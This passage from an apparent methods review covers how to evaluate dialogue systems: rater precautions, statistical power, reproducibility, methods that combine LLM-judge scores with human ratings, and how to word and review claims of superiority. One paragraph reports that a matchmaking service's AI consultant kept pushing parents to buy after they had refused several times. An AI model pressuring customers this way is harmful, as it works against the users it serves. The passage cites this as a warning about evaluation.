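2. Rate all the systems in the same study. Smith and colleagues found that scores for a single system depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were available. A score from last year's paper is therefore not a fair baseline.
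3. Hide the systems' names, and remove obvious clues such as a chatbot introducing itself.
4. Randomise the order of the systems and which one appears on the left. The first system that people see can affect how they score the next.
5. Limit how much any one person contributes. Smith and colleagues allowed each worker one conversation per question for each system or pair.
6. Include a comparison with a known answer. Li and colleagues started every worker with a conversation between two people and one with a weak chatbot, and dropped those who didn't prefer the first. Asking workers to rate one good conversation is a weaker check, since a worker who gives everything top marks will pass.
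7. Compare a system with itself. When Li and colleagues showed the same system on both sides, the votes split almost evenly, as they should.
8. Check whether raters are using AI to do the task.

The last precaution is now one of the most important. If a rater pastes two conversations into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the team pays human rates for an LLM judge and reports its biases as human preferences. Older attention checks don't catch this, because any current model could recognise Ji and colleagues' garbled decoy and write a plausible reason for its choice. A team can forbid AI use in the instructions, block copying, and look for answers that arrive faster than anyone could read. It can also compare each rater's votes with those of popular models, since almost perfect agreement with one model over many close pairs would be suspicious. None of these checks is conclusive, so for an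 important claim the safest option may be to have a smaller group of raters work under supervision.

Attention checks can also remove attentive raters. Someone who prefers a weak chatbot's short answers may fail a check that assumes everyone prefers a stronger chatbot's longer ones. Each check should have a known answer that hardly any attentive person would dispute, and the team should report the result with and without the raters it dropped.

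### Is human evaluation a good enough standard?

Many published human evaluations would not meet these requirements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper on sample sizes in language research, examines 117 comparisons between a new system and its best baseline, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 outputs or fewer. For about a third, the papers didn't report how many ratings each output received. In simulations based on several large rating datasets, the most common design, with 100 outputs and three raters each, typically had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, much more than most competing systems differ by.

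Small studies also exaggerate the differences that they do find. If raters truly prefer one system 55% of the time and a team collects 100 judgments, a system needs at least 61 votes for a significant result. The better system will get them only about 13% of the time, and the team will then report a lead of at least 22 points when the real one is 10. If journals and conferences mainly accept significant results, readers will mostly see the studies that overstate the lead. Papers often omit even basic statistics. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, cites an earlier finding that only 23% of papers on text generation reported significance tests.

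Other researchers can't always repeat human evaluations. The ReproHum project tests this by having new teams rerun published ones. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) reran part of a study of automatically written explanations for fact-checks. They had people rank three explanations for each of 40 inputs by how much of the relevant information they covered. Their results differed slightly from the originals but supported the same main conclusions.

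This is one encouraging case, but a team can attempt such a test only if enough information about the original survives. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reran a human evaluation of a tool for detecting translation errors, with assistance from the original researchers. It cites "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws", which argues that nobody can assess the reproducibility of past human evaluations in the field. Inconsistent terms add to the difficulty. Mehri and colleagues note that papers use "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" for much the same quality, and that most large rating projects invent a new scheme.

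### Do ratings predict outcomes?

A human evaluation can be large and repeatable and still measure something that doesn't matter to users. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quality scores predict sales. It used 60 conversations between human consultants at a Chinese matchmaking service and parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 25 ended in a purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

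The overall score had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with purchases. How fully the consultant found out what the parents needed (0.37) and how well the consultant judged when to move on or wait (0.35) were the only two of the seven qualities that correlated more strongly. How well the consultant remembered earlier details had almost no correlation with purchases (0.02). Including qualities like this one probably weakened the overall score's correlation, although with 60 conversations the difference between 0.27 and 0.37 could easily be chance.

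In an earlier pilot, the service's AI consultant got slightly higher quality scores than the human consultants but made no sales. The comparison was unfair because Chen and colleagues had picked the human conversations from completed sales. A separate test is more informative about what to rate. They compared the AI's next reply with a human consultant's at 50 points in successful conversations, and each side won 19 times, with 12 ties. Yet in the pilot's whole conversations, the AI scored only 1.6 for pacing, compared with 2.4 for the human consultants. It often kept pushing for a sale after the parent had refused several times, which ratings of single replies could easily miss.

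The study is indirect evidence about human evaluation, since a language model gave the scores. Chen and colleagues argue that human raters using the same seven qualities would have had the same problem, which is plausible but untested. The scores may also partly reflect the customer, because a willing buyer makes any consultant's pacing look good. A sale isn't always a good outcome for the user. In half of the successful conversations Chen and colleagues examined, the parents' trust later suffered, and 43% mentioned a refund. A team that replaced ratings with sales would need to check that it wasn't rewarding pressure on customers.

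### What the faults mean for the rule

A poor human evaluation can be worse evidence than a good metric. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a suggestion that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human ratings when there are too few ratings. This is a fair objection to how many researchers apply the rule, which is to accept any human evaluation. A reviewer who accepts 100 human votes on two closely matched chatbots but rejects thousands of verdicts from an automatic judge that has ranked similar systems well may be choosing the weaker evidence.

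A human evaluation that is too small usually finds no clear winner, and the team can then collect more judgments. Collecting more automatic scores, as shown earlier, doesn't correct a metric that favours one system. Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share either, but that bias matters less when the claim is about what such people prefer.

A weak link between ratings and outcomes doesn't make metrics a better basis for a claim, because researchers usually validate metrics against ratings. Suppose a metric correlates with human ratings at 0.6, and the ratings correlate with purchases at 0.3. If the metric's errors are unrelated to purchases, it will correlate with purchases at only about 0.18. A metric trained directly on outcomes could do better. Where a team can run one, an A/B test that measures the outcome itself gives stronger evidence than either ratings or a metric.

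The rule should therefore require, at minimum, raters who suit the claim and a study large enough to detect the smallest difference the team would consider worth reporting. For example, 100 judgments are too few to reliably detect a 55% preference, however carefully the team chooses its raters.

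## Combining human ratings with metric scores

A hundred human ratings give an estimate that is right on average but imprecise. A metric can score thousands of replies, but its average may be wrong by a different amount for each system. Researchers can get some of the benefit of both by having people rate a random sample of the replies, measuring how far the metric is off on that sample, and correcting the metric's overall average by that amount:

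$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the average metric score $m$ over all $N$ outputs. The second is the average gap between the human rating $h$ and the metric score on the $n$ outputs that people rated.

In an invented example, an LLM judge scores 1,000 replies from each of two systems on a 5-point scale, and people rate 100 of each system's replies, chosen at random.

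| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all 1,000 replies | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| Judge's average, the 100 rated replies | 3.57 | 3.82 |
| Human average, the same 100 replies | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| Human average minus judge's average | +0.15 | −0.32 |
| Corrected average | 3.75 | 3.48 |

The judge scores B 0.20 higher than A, but after the correction A leads by 0.27. If the standard deviation is 1 for the human ratings, 0.9 for the judge's scores and 0.8 for the differences between the two, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.04 to 0.50. The human ratings alone give A a lead of 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50, which includes a tie.

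The extra precision comes from the judge's scores for the replies that nobody rated. The judge gave A's rated replies 3.57 on average and all of A's replies 3.60, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than A's usual output. The correction therefore raises A's human average from 3.72 to 3.75. It doesn't require knowing why the judge makes mistakes, because the random sample measures their average size.

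The team has to measure the gap separately for each system. Pooling the two samples would subtract 0.085 from both averages and leave B's lead unchanged at 0.20. The team also can't correct the scores and then treat them as 1,000 human ratings per system. That would give an interval of 0.19 to 0.35, which is far too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in a gap measured on only 100 replies.

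### Control variates

The method is older than LLM judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, adapted it from control variates, a standard technique for making simulations more precise. They shifted the metric scores so that their average over all outputs was zero, subtracted a scaled version of each score from the human rating of the same output, and averaged the results. The subtraction doesn't change the expected result, but it removes some of the variation between outputs.

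How much it helps depends on two quantities. One is the correlation $\rho$ between the metric and an output's true quality, meaning the average rating it would get from a very large number of people. The other is the noise in single ratings, $\gamma$, which is the variance between people rating the same output divided by the variance in true quality. If the metric has scored many more outputs than people have, the method divides the number of ratings needed by

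$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

Chaganty and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. The metrics, which included ROUGE-L and a sentence-embedding score, reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7–13%. The team also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could do better in the worst case, so further savings would have to come from better metrics or less noisy ratings. The same metrics would have saved 30–41% with noise-free ratings, and a perfect metric would have saved 58–86% with the same raters.

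Having people correct a summary and then counting their edits gave less noisy ratings, reducing $\gamma$ from 1.00 to 0.36. A team would need about a third fewer summaries for the same relative precision, but at the prices Chaganty and colleagues paid, each would cost $0.40 instead of $0.15, so the total cost would be higher.

### Bayesian mixing and the Spot the Bot test

In their 2022 paper, von Däniken and colleagues combined human ratings with metric scores using their model of metric error, in which a metric rates some bad replies as good and some good replies as bad. The human ratings first give a range of plausible values for a system's share of good replies. The metric's scores then narrow that range, and how much they narrow it depends on the metric's error rates. Those rates are also uncertain, so the method averages over their plausible values.

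The team tried this with USR on data from Spot the Bot, an evaluation in which readers guess whether each speaker is a human or a bot. The readers took Blenderbot for a human in 38% of cases, Lost in Conversation in 30%, and a simpler system called KVMemNN in 24%. The table shows the estimated probability that the first chatbot in each pair is really better. The difference counts as significant if this probability exceeds 97.5%.

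| Ratings per chatbot | Blenderbot over Lost in Conversation | Blenderbot over KVMemNN | Lost in Conversation over KVMemNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 human | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 human | 88.2% | 98.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 human and 10,000 USR | 88.9% | 98.9% | 85.1% |

With 600 human ratings, all three pairs can be told apart. With 100, only one can, and adding 10,000 USR scores doesn't change that. The test favored USR in one respect, because the team seems to have estimated USR's error rates from all 600 ratings, which a team with only 100 couldn't do. However, USR scored single turns, while people judged a speaker over a stretch of conversation, and this mismatch may partly explain why the USR scores didn't help.

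More metric scores can't make up for uncertain error rates. In a similar test on translations, von Däniken and colleagues calculated that even a billion BLEU scores wouldn't have helped, because 527 human ratings left BLEU's error rates too uncertain. They also give a more hopeful example, in which 2,500 human ratings and 10,000 scores from a metric with 70% accuracy can detect about the same difference as 5,000 human ratings. But that calculation appears to assume the error rates are known, and a team evaluating a new system doesn't know them.

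*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to choices between two systems, including ties. It also added a procedure to reduce the number of human ratings needed. People rate a small batch of outputs for every pair of systems, the model combines these ratings with the metric's, and any pair with a clear winner drops out. The remaining ratings go to the pairs still undecided.

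On chatbots, combining human ratings with metric scores needed 49–53% as many ratings as the full human evaluation, depending on the metric. The same procedure without a metric needed 59%, so most of the saving came from stopping early on easy pairs.

Stopping early also raises the risk of declaring a winner by chance, because the test is repeated after every batch. Even without a metric, the procedure declared a winner in 7% of the chatbot pairs and 35% of the translation pairs where the full human evaluation had found no significant difference. Deriu and colleagues suggest that such extra findings come from the larger number of scores, but that can't explain the ones that occur without metric scores. A team that wants to stop early should use a test designed for repeated checks.

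*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also accounts for a judge's true- and false-positive rates in its estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

The formula at the start of this section is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. They developed it for many kinds of estimate, including regression coefficients. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for a simple average, PPI is essentially the method of Chaganty and colleagues. The main change since 2018 is that the best automatic judges correlate much better with human ratings than ROUGE does.

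Basic PPI can be less precise than the human ratings alone if the metric is poor, because it adds the metric's noise to theirs. A later version, PPI++, prevents this with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{all}} - \bar m_{\text{rated}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human rating, and the bracket is the difference between the metric's average over all outputs and its average over the rated ones. With $\lambda = 1$ this is basic PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just the average human rating. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how closely the metric follows the ratings, and the software estimates it from the rated sample. In the example above, $\lambda$ would be about 0.72, which gives A a lead of 0.26 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.47.

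### How many ratings the metric is worth

The effective sample size is the number of human ratings that would alone give the same precision as the combined estimate. With the best weight, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the metric and the ratings that the team actually collects, so noisy raters lower it. The table shows what 100 human ratings are worth.

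| Squared correlation $\rho^2$ | 1,000 outputs scored | Unlimited outputs scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (USR's turn-level correlation of 0.42) | 119 | 121 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 217 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 357 | 500 |

USR's scores for 1,000 replies add about as much precision as 19 extra human ratings, and scoring a million replies would raise that to only about 21. Improving the metric helps far more than scoring more replies. A judge like GPT-6 Luna would add almost nothing, because its verdicts had a kappa of only 0.05 with the human votes in Han and Kim's study. PPI would correct the judge's bias, but the estimate would be only about as precise as one from the human votes alone.

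The relevant correlation also depends on the comparison. If two systems reply to the same contexts, the team should analyse the difference between their ratings in each context, so the judge's differences need to correlate with the human ones. Part of a judge's ordinary correlation with raters may come from recognising difficult contexts, and that part cancels out in the difference. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.65 for the same reply and at 0.45 for the other system's reply to the same context. If the two systems' scores correlate at 0.5, for both the judge and the raters, and all scores have the same spread, the judge's differences correlate with the human ones at only 0.40. With the judge, 100 rated contexts are then worth 117, rather than the 161 that a correlation of 0.65 would give.

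### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that when an automatic judge is right no more often than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting its scores with human ratings can be more precise than using twice as many human ratings alone. This is true no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

For example, suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers are correct and that the judge is right about 90% of them. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If it accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.20, and 100 human ratings combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 125 human ratings alone. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and its 100 mistakes are all correct answers that it also rejects. The combination is then worth at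 most 180 human ratings. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its scores would add nothing to the human ratings.

The proof applies when the human rating and the judge's verdict are both yes-or-no, the team picks outputs for rating purely at random, and the judge is right at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI itself when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. The limit rises as the judge improves. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum rises from two to four times.

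The condition on accuracy often fails in comparisons of chatbots. When two chatbots are evenly matched, each wins about half the votes, so a judge that agrees with 80% of votes is right more often than either chatbot wins. If the judge's mistakes favour neither side and there are no ties, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 80% agreement, adding the judge's ratings can then make human votes as informative as up to 1.6 times as many votes alone. This limit would rise to almost 2 times at the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4, and to 2.6 times at the 89.3% reported in the 2026 study of spoken dialogue, although each human label in that study took five experts.

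So a strong judge can do only slightly better than a factor of two in close comparisons. In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found a larger gain only when a leading model judged a much weaker one or, by a small margin, when the judge gave probabilities. Other studies they reviewed rarely found gains above 50%. Newer judges should do better where they follow human ratings more closely, but a claim that would need 400 human ratings without a judge will probably still need at least 100.

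### A procedure for a mixed evaluation

Arawjo uses extensive simulations to derive steps for studies that combine human ratings with an LLM judge. Here is how they apply to dialogue systems.

1. Check that the design is worthwhile. There should be many more outputs than people can rate, and people should largely agree on the quality in question.
2. Tune the judge on different data from the outputs that people will rate for the correction.
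3. Choose the outputs for rating at random within each system. If the systems replied to the same contexts, people should rate every system's reply to the chosen contexts.
4. Collect at least 30 human ratings per system. Arawjo's software reports no corrected results below 15.
5. Calculate the squared correlation between the judge and the human ratings. It should be at least 0.4. Below 0.2, use the human ratings alone.
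6. Apply the correction however well the judge agrees with people, since high agreement can go with a high risk of false findings.
7. Report the correlation and the effective sample size with the corrected result.

The thresholds in step 5 come from simulations with 1,000 scored outputs. At a squared correlation of 0.4, using the judge's scores was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human ratings on average, and 1.36 times as many in the least favourable case. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%. But 30 ratings are too few to show reliably which side of a threshold a judge is on. If the true squared correlation is 0.4, the estimate from 30 ratings will typically fall between about 0.12 and 0.65. A team should therefore estimate the squared correlation from an earlier, larger study where it can, or pool ratings from several systems for this purpose only.

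Thirty ratings are the minimum for the method to work, but they are too few to support most claims. With a squared correlation of 0.4 and 300 scored outputs, they give an estimate about as precise as 47 ratings would without the metric. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.58 points between two systems, but most published improvements are smaller.

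Arawjo tested the correction on the essays described earlier, where six judges had produced a false difference between topics. Across 300 random choices of which essays people rated, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, while the uncorrected analysis did so every time. Using the human ratings alone also gave a rate of 3.7%, but the corrected analysis was more precise.

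### Working out the number of ratings in advance

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) starts instead from the precision that a study needs. An LLM scores every output, and people then rate a random subset. The estimation method comes from research on missing data, because unrated outputs are like missing answers in a survey. The estimate stays valid even if the LLM predicts human ratings badly, because the researchers know each output's chance of being in the subset.

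If a study would need $n^*$ ratings without a judge, the number it needs with one is

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}$$

This is the effective-sample-size formula rearranged. The number of human ratings needed never falls below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, however many outputs the judge scores. In Kim's example, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if the squared correlation is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs.

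The saving is smaller for a typical claim about dialogue. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a 5-point scale with 80% power takes about 392 ratings per system if the standard deviation is 1. With 4,000 scored replies per system, a judge with a squared correlation of 0.4 reduces the number of ratings to 245, and USR reduces it to 329. The better judge would save about $206 across the two systems at the $0.70 per rating that Chiang and Lee paid an English teacher. But scoring the 8,000 replies could have cost nearly that much at the price they paid for model-based evaluation. The design makes more sense with a cheaper judge or with expensive raters such as doctors, whose time is Kim's main concern.

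The formula depends on a correlation that the team has to guess or take from a pilot study. If the team plans for a squared correlation of 0.7 and collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 0.4, those ratings are equivalent to 106 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The formula can also produce very small sample sizes. With a squared correlation of 0.8, a study that would otherwise need 50 ratings could in theory need little more than 10, which is below Arawjo's minimum.

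A team can also have people rate more of the outputs that the judge handles badly, such as emotional conversations, and fewer of those it handles well. The analysis then has to weight each rating to reflect its chance of selection. In one of Kim's examples, the squared correlation is 0.8 for half of the outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best split needs 94 ratings to match 200, compared with about 101 for a simple random sample. Savings reach 12.9% when the judge is excellent on most outputs and very poor on the rest, but the method is hardly worth the complication for more typical gaps, where it saves around 2%.

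### How the correction fails

The correction depends on the rated outputs being a fair sample. Suppose the judge in the first example overrates B mainly because B writes long replies, and the team gives raters only short ones to save money. The measured gap for B might then be −0.05 instead of −0.32, which would make B's corrected average 3.75, level with A's. The sample can also become biased by accident if raters skip long or unpleasant conversations. The team should also sample and count whole conversations, not single replies.

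Tuning the judge on the rated outputs causes a similar error. The judge then agrees with people better on those outputs than on others, so the correction comes out too small. A team that has done this needs a new random sample.

With few ratings, both the gap and the weight $\lambda$ are uncertain, and PPI can do worse than using the human ratings alone. In Arawjo's simulated test of shorter, plainer feedback, people rated 15 sessions under each version. The corrected estimate was close to the truth on average, but it reversed the judge's wrong verdict in only about 63% of 60 simulated studies.

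Perfect agreement on a small sample creates a different problem. If a judge matches people on all 30 rated replies, the measured gap and its apparent uncertainty are both zero, so PPI treats the judge as perfect. Yet a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would match all 30 in about one sample in five. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items per system to the rated sample, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, and disclosing the addition.

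Poor human ratings are harder to detect, because PPI pulls the result towards whatever the raters say. If the raters judge the wrong quality, the corrected ranking will reflect that quality. The worst case may be raters who secretly use an LLM. Their ratings would agree closely with the judge's, so the correction would be tiny and the effective sample size would look large.

### When a corrected result can support a claim

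A corrected result can support a claim of superiority if people rated a random sample of each system's outputs and the interval for the corrected difference excludes zero. This fits the rule because the result still estimates the average human rating, and the metric only makes that estimate more precise. The raters have to suit the claim, as in an ordinary human evaluation.

The team should also choose the judge before it sees any results. In the first example, A's lead was significant only when the team combined the judge's scores with the human ratings. That gain is legitimate if the team had planned to use that judge, but the result would be much weaker evidence if the team had tried five judges and reported the one that made the difference significant.

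With dialogue, the scored conversations also have to be of the same kind as the rated ones. A company with a live chatbot may have thousands of logged conversations for a judge to score. A research group that pays people to chat with its system has to pay for every extra conversation, even if nobody rates it. The group could generate extra conversations with simulated users, but the gap measured on conversations with real people may not apply to them, and systems can rank differently on simulated conversations, as the self-chat experiments found. For a claim about conversations with people, the group may do better to spend the money on more human ratings.

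## Writing and reviewing a claim of superiority

Authors can run a sound evaluation and still claim more than it supports. Suppose crowd workers prefer chatbot A to chatbot B after five minutes of conversation, and A's developers write that it "is better". Readers may assume that A is also better in longer conversations, with other users, and at giving accurate answers. A claim should name both systems, who or what judged them, and the kind of conversation.

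### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports, using invented results for systems A and B.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Metric score alone | "A scored higher than B on this metric in these conversations." |
| Metric validated on other systems | "A scored higher than B on a metric that ordered 45 of 50 earlier pairs of systems as raters did. We have not tested whether people prefer A." |
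| Metric validated on these systems | "A scored higher than B, and human ratings of 100 replies from each showed no clear sign that the metric favours either." |
| Human evaluation | "In conversations of this kind, 57% of these raters preferred A to B (95% interval 52–62%)." |
| Human and metric scores combined with correction | "We estimate that these raters would score A 0.26 points above B (95% interval 0.04–0.47), based on 100 human ratings and 1,000 judge scores per system." |

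The evidence in the third row is weaker than it looks. If the gaps between human and metric scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, 100 ratings per system will miss a bias of 0.2 points more than half the time. A team that already has these ratings should use them to correct the metric's scores, which would give it the kind of evidence in the last row.

In the second row, authors who know how often people agreed with past leads of this size can report that figure and say that people would probably prefer A. They should make clear that this is a prediction.

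Some common claims need specific evidence. "State of the art" requires a comparison with all the leading rivals. "As good as" requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters, and a non-significant result often doesn't rule out a large one. Authors should also say whether a result covers only the conversations they tested or similar conversations in general. NIST AI 800-3 (2026) makes this distinction for benchmark questions. The broader claim needs a wider interval, because another set of conversations might have given a different result.

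### What current rules require

None of the main rules and guidelines requires human comparison of the systems. Many dialogue papers go through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the reviewing service for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. ARR gives reviewers a list of common problems, the first of which is "LLM-only evaluation without validation". Reviewers should check whether a paper sufficiently validates its LLM judge for the context in which the judge is used. A paper can therefore claim superiority from a judge's scores alone if its reviewers accept the validation. ARR doesn't define "sufficiently", so reviewers can reasonably disagree.

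The list also includes presenting the best result from an unknown number of trials, comparing a system with a poorly tuned baseline, and making claims broader than the sample supports. ARR says the main results should "ideally" include information about statistical significance.

A reviewer can still ask for a human evaluation, but has to explain why the claim depends on it. ARR warns reviewers against treating every possible extra experiment as a reason to reject a paper, and authors can report reviewers who do. "There is no human evaluation" is a poor objection by itself. A better one gives the authors a specific concern to answer, such as "The abstract claims that users prefer this system, but the judge may favour its longer replies."

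Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) must complete its checklist on responsible research, where they state, for example, whether a reported result is an average, a maximum or a single run. According to ACL, they may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without a full review, as ARR's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains. Since EMNLP 2025, the completed checklist has also appeared with each accepted paper.

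The checklist has a section on human raters, which only authors who used them have to complete. They must report the raters' instructions, recruitment, payment and consent. The closest questions for an LLM judge concern software and its settings, so a human evaluation involves more paperwork. This gives authors a small incentive to avoid the human evaluation that a claim of superiority should have.

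In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models, and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective.

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, built on that draft in its first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for evaluators who test other organisations' models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating automated scores against human judgments of a representative sample. It also suggests using automated evaluation as a baseline or screening tool, with periodic human review. This is close to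 the rule for dialogue metrics, but the document mainly covers capability tests and leaves out the interpretation of results, so it doesn't settle when a score can support a claim that users prefer one chatbot to another.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked the automated scores, but doesn't set a minimum. Mehri and Eskenazi's rule for USR is therefore stricter than anything in these documents.

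### What to report about a metric

Arawjo gives a checklist for studies that combine human ratings with an LLM judge. This checklist and the recommendations of ARR, NAAIMES and the Canadian institute suggest that authors should report the following:

- The exact version of the metric. For an LLM judge, this means the model version, prompt and settings, and how the authors handled ties and the order of the answers.
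- How they validated it. They should say which systems produced the rated outputs, how they chose those outputs, who the raters were and how well the raters agreed. They should also give the metric's average error for each system, since an overall agreement rate can hide a bias.
- Whether they also used the metric, or a similar one, for tuning or training.
- A confidence interval for the difference between the systems.
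- Every version they tried, with its score, including the versions they discarded.
- Any connection between the evaluators, the judge's provider and the systems' developers.

Authors who correct the judge's scores should also report the squared correlation with human ratings and the effective sample size. In an example write-up of the essay study described earlier, Arawjo reports a squared correlation of 0.42 and an effective sample size of 47 per topic, from 30 human-rated essays. Readers can see from this that the 860 judge scores added the equivalent of only 17 human-rated essays per topic.

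The interval should be for the difference, because separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The Canadian institute warns of overlapping intervals when two models answer 83 and 87 out of 100 questions correctly, which is fair for 100 questions. If the models answered 830 and 870 out of 1,000 correctly, their intervals would still overlap (80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%), but a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent finds a significant difference (p = 0.01).

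Authors also need to keep enough conversations for the final test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. A team with 500 conversations would then have at most 150 for the final test. With one independent judgment per conversation, the true preference would have to be about 61% for the team to have an 80% chance of a significant result. NAAIMES notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more than the percentages. A team that plans to claim superiority should therefore size the final test first and tune on the remaining conversations.

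### A specimen review

Here is an invented abstract that makes several of these mistakes.

> We present Larch, a chatbot for everyday conversation. A leading LLM judge prefers Larch to Basil, the previous best system, in 58% of comparisons. Since the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time, this shows that Larch is significantly more engaging than existing chatbots.

A reviewer could ask the following questions, starting with the claim because it determines what evidence the paper needs.

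1. What does the paper claim? It claims that Larch is more engaging than "existing chatbots", but it tests only one rival. The judge's prompt asked which conversation was "better" and didn't mention engagement.
2. Who took part in the conversations? Another language model played the user, so no person talked to either system.
3. How many comparisons were there? Larch won 116 out of 200. The 95% interval runs from 51% to 65%, which would be just enough for significance if the team had tested only one version.
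4. How many versions did the team try? It tried twelve prompts on the same 200 opening messages and reported the best. If all twelve versions were exactly as good as Basil and their results were independent, the best would typically win about 56% of comparisons. There would be a 16% chance of at least one reaching 58%.
5. Did the team choose the prompt with the same judge? It did, so the winning prompt may suit this judge's tastes. Larch's replies are also twice as long as Basil's, and some judges favour length.
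6. Did Basil get the same care? The team ran it with a single prompt written for an older model. NAAIMES points out that a prompt that doesn't work well on a model reveals little about what the model can do.
7. Where does the 85% come from? It comes from a study of other systems' answers to short questions. It can't show whether the judge favours Larch over Basil.

A reviewer who asked only the third question would have thought the result was sound. The answers to the fourth and fifth weaken it most, and the reviewer can find them only if the paper reports its tuning.

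The reviewer should give the authors a choice between narrowing the claim and testing it with people. Suppose they choose the first option. They give Basil the same amount of tuning and run both systems on 200 new conversations, where Larch wins 108 comparisons. They could then write:

> We present Larch, a chatbot for everyday conversation. We used an LLM judge to choose it from twelve versions. In 200 new comparisons based on simulated conversations, the same judge preferred Larch to a similarly tuned Basil 54% of the time (95% interval 47–61%). This does not establish a difference between the systems, and we have not tested which one people prefer.

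This version no longer claims superiority, so the paper needs another contribution, such as a cheaper way to build the chatbot. ARR tells reviewers that a paper's system doesn't have to beat the best existing one, so the smaller claim shouldn't count against the paper.

If the authors want to keep a claim about users, they need a human evaluation. Suppose 400 people each talk to both systems in random order and choose one, and 228 choose Larch. The authors could then write:

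> After short conversations with both systems, 57% of 400 paid crowd workers said they would rather keep talking to Larch than to Basil (95% interval 52–62%). Larch's replies were about twice as long as Basil's. We did not test longer conversations or repeated use.

The lead is slightly smaller than in the original abstract, but the evidence for it is much better. Each person voted once, so the votes are independent, and the team chose Larch before the study began. The sample was also large enough, since 400 votes give about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57%.

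### What audits of published papers found

Researchers have often claimed superiority on less evidence than this. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. A growing number drew conclusions only from differences in BLEU scores, without a significance test or a human evaluation. Some authors copied scores from earlier papers without checking that both teams had used the same data and computed the metric the same way. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics they claimed were better than BLEU.

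Dialogue researchers did better in one respect. Almost all the papers in the 2020 survey discussed earlier included a human evaluation, perhaps partly because BLEU had a poor reputation in dialogue by then. If so, the habit could weaken now that LLM judges agree much better with people.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* extended the checks to other kinds of generated text in 2022. It compared 66 recent papers with its own recommendations for good evaluation and found large gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) audited more than 400 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Arawjo reports that only 16% of them included any statistics. Because these papers introduced benchmarks rather than new systems, the figure doesn't show how often claims of superiority lack an interval. But later papers often copy the way a benchmark's creators report results.

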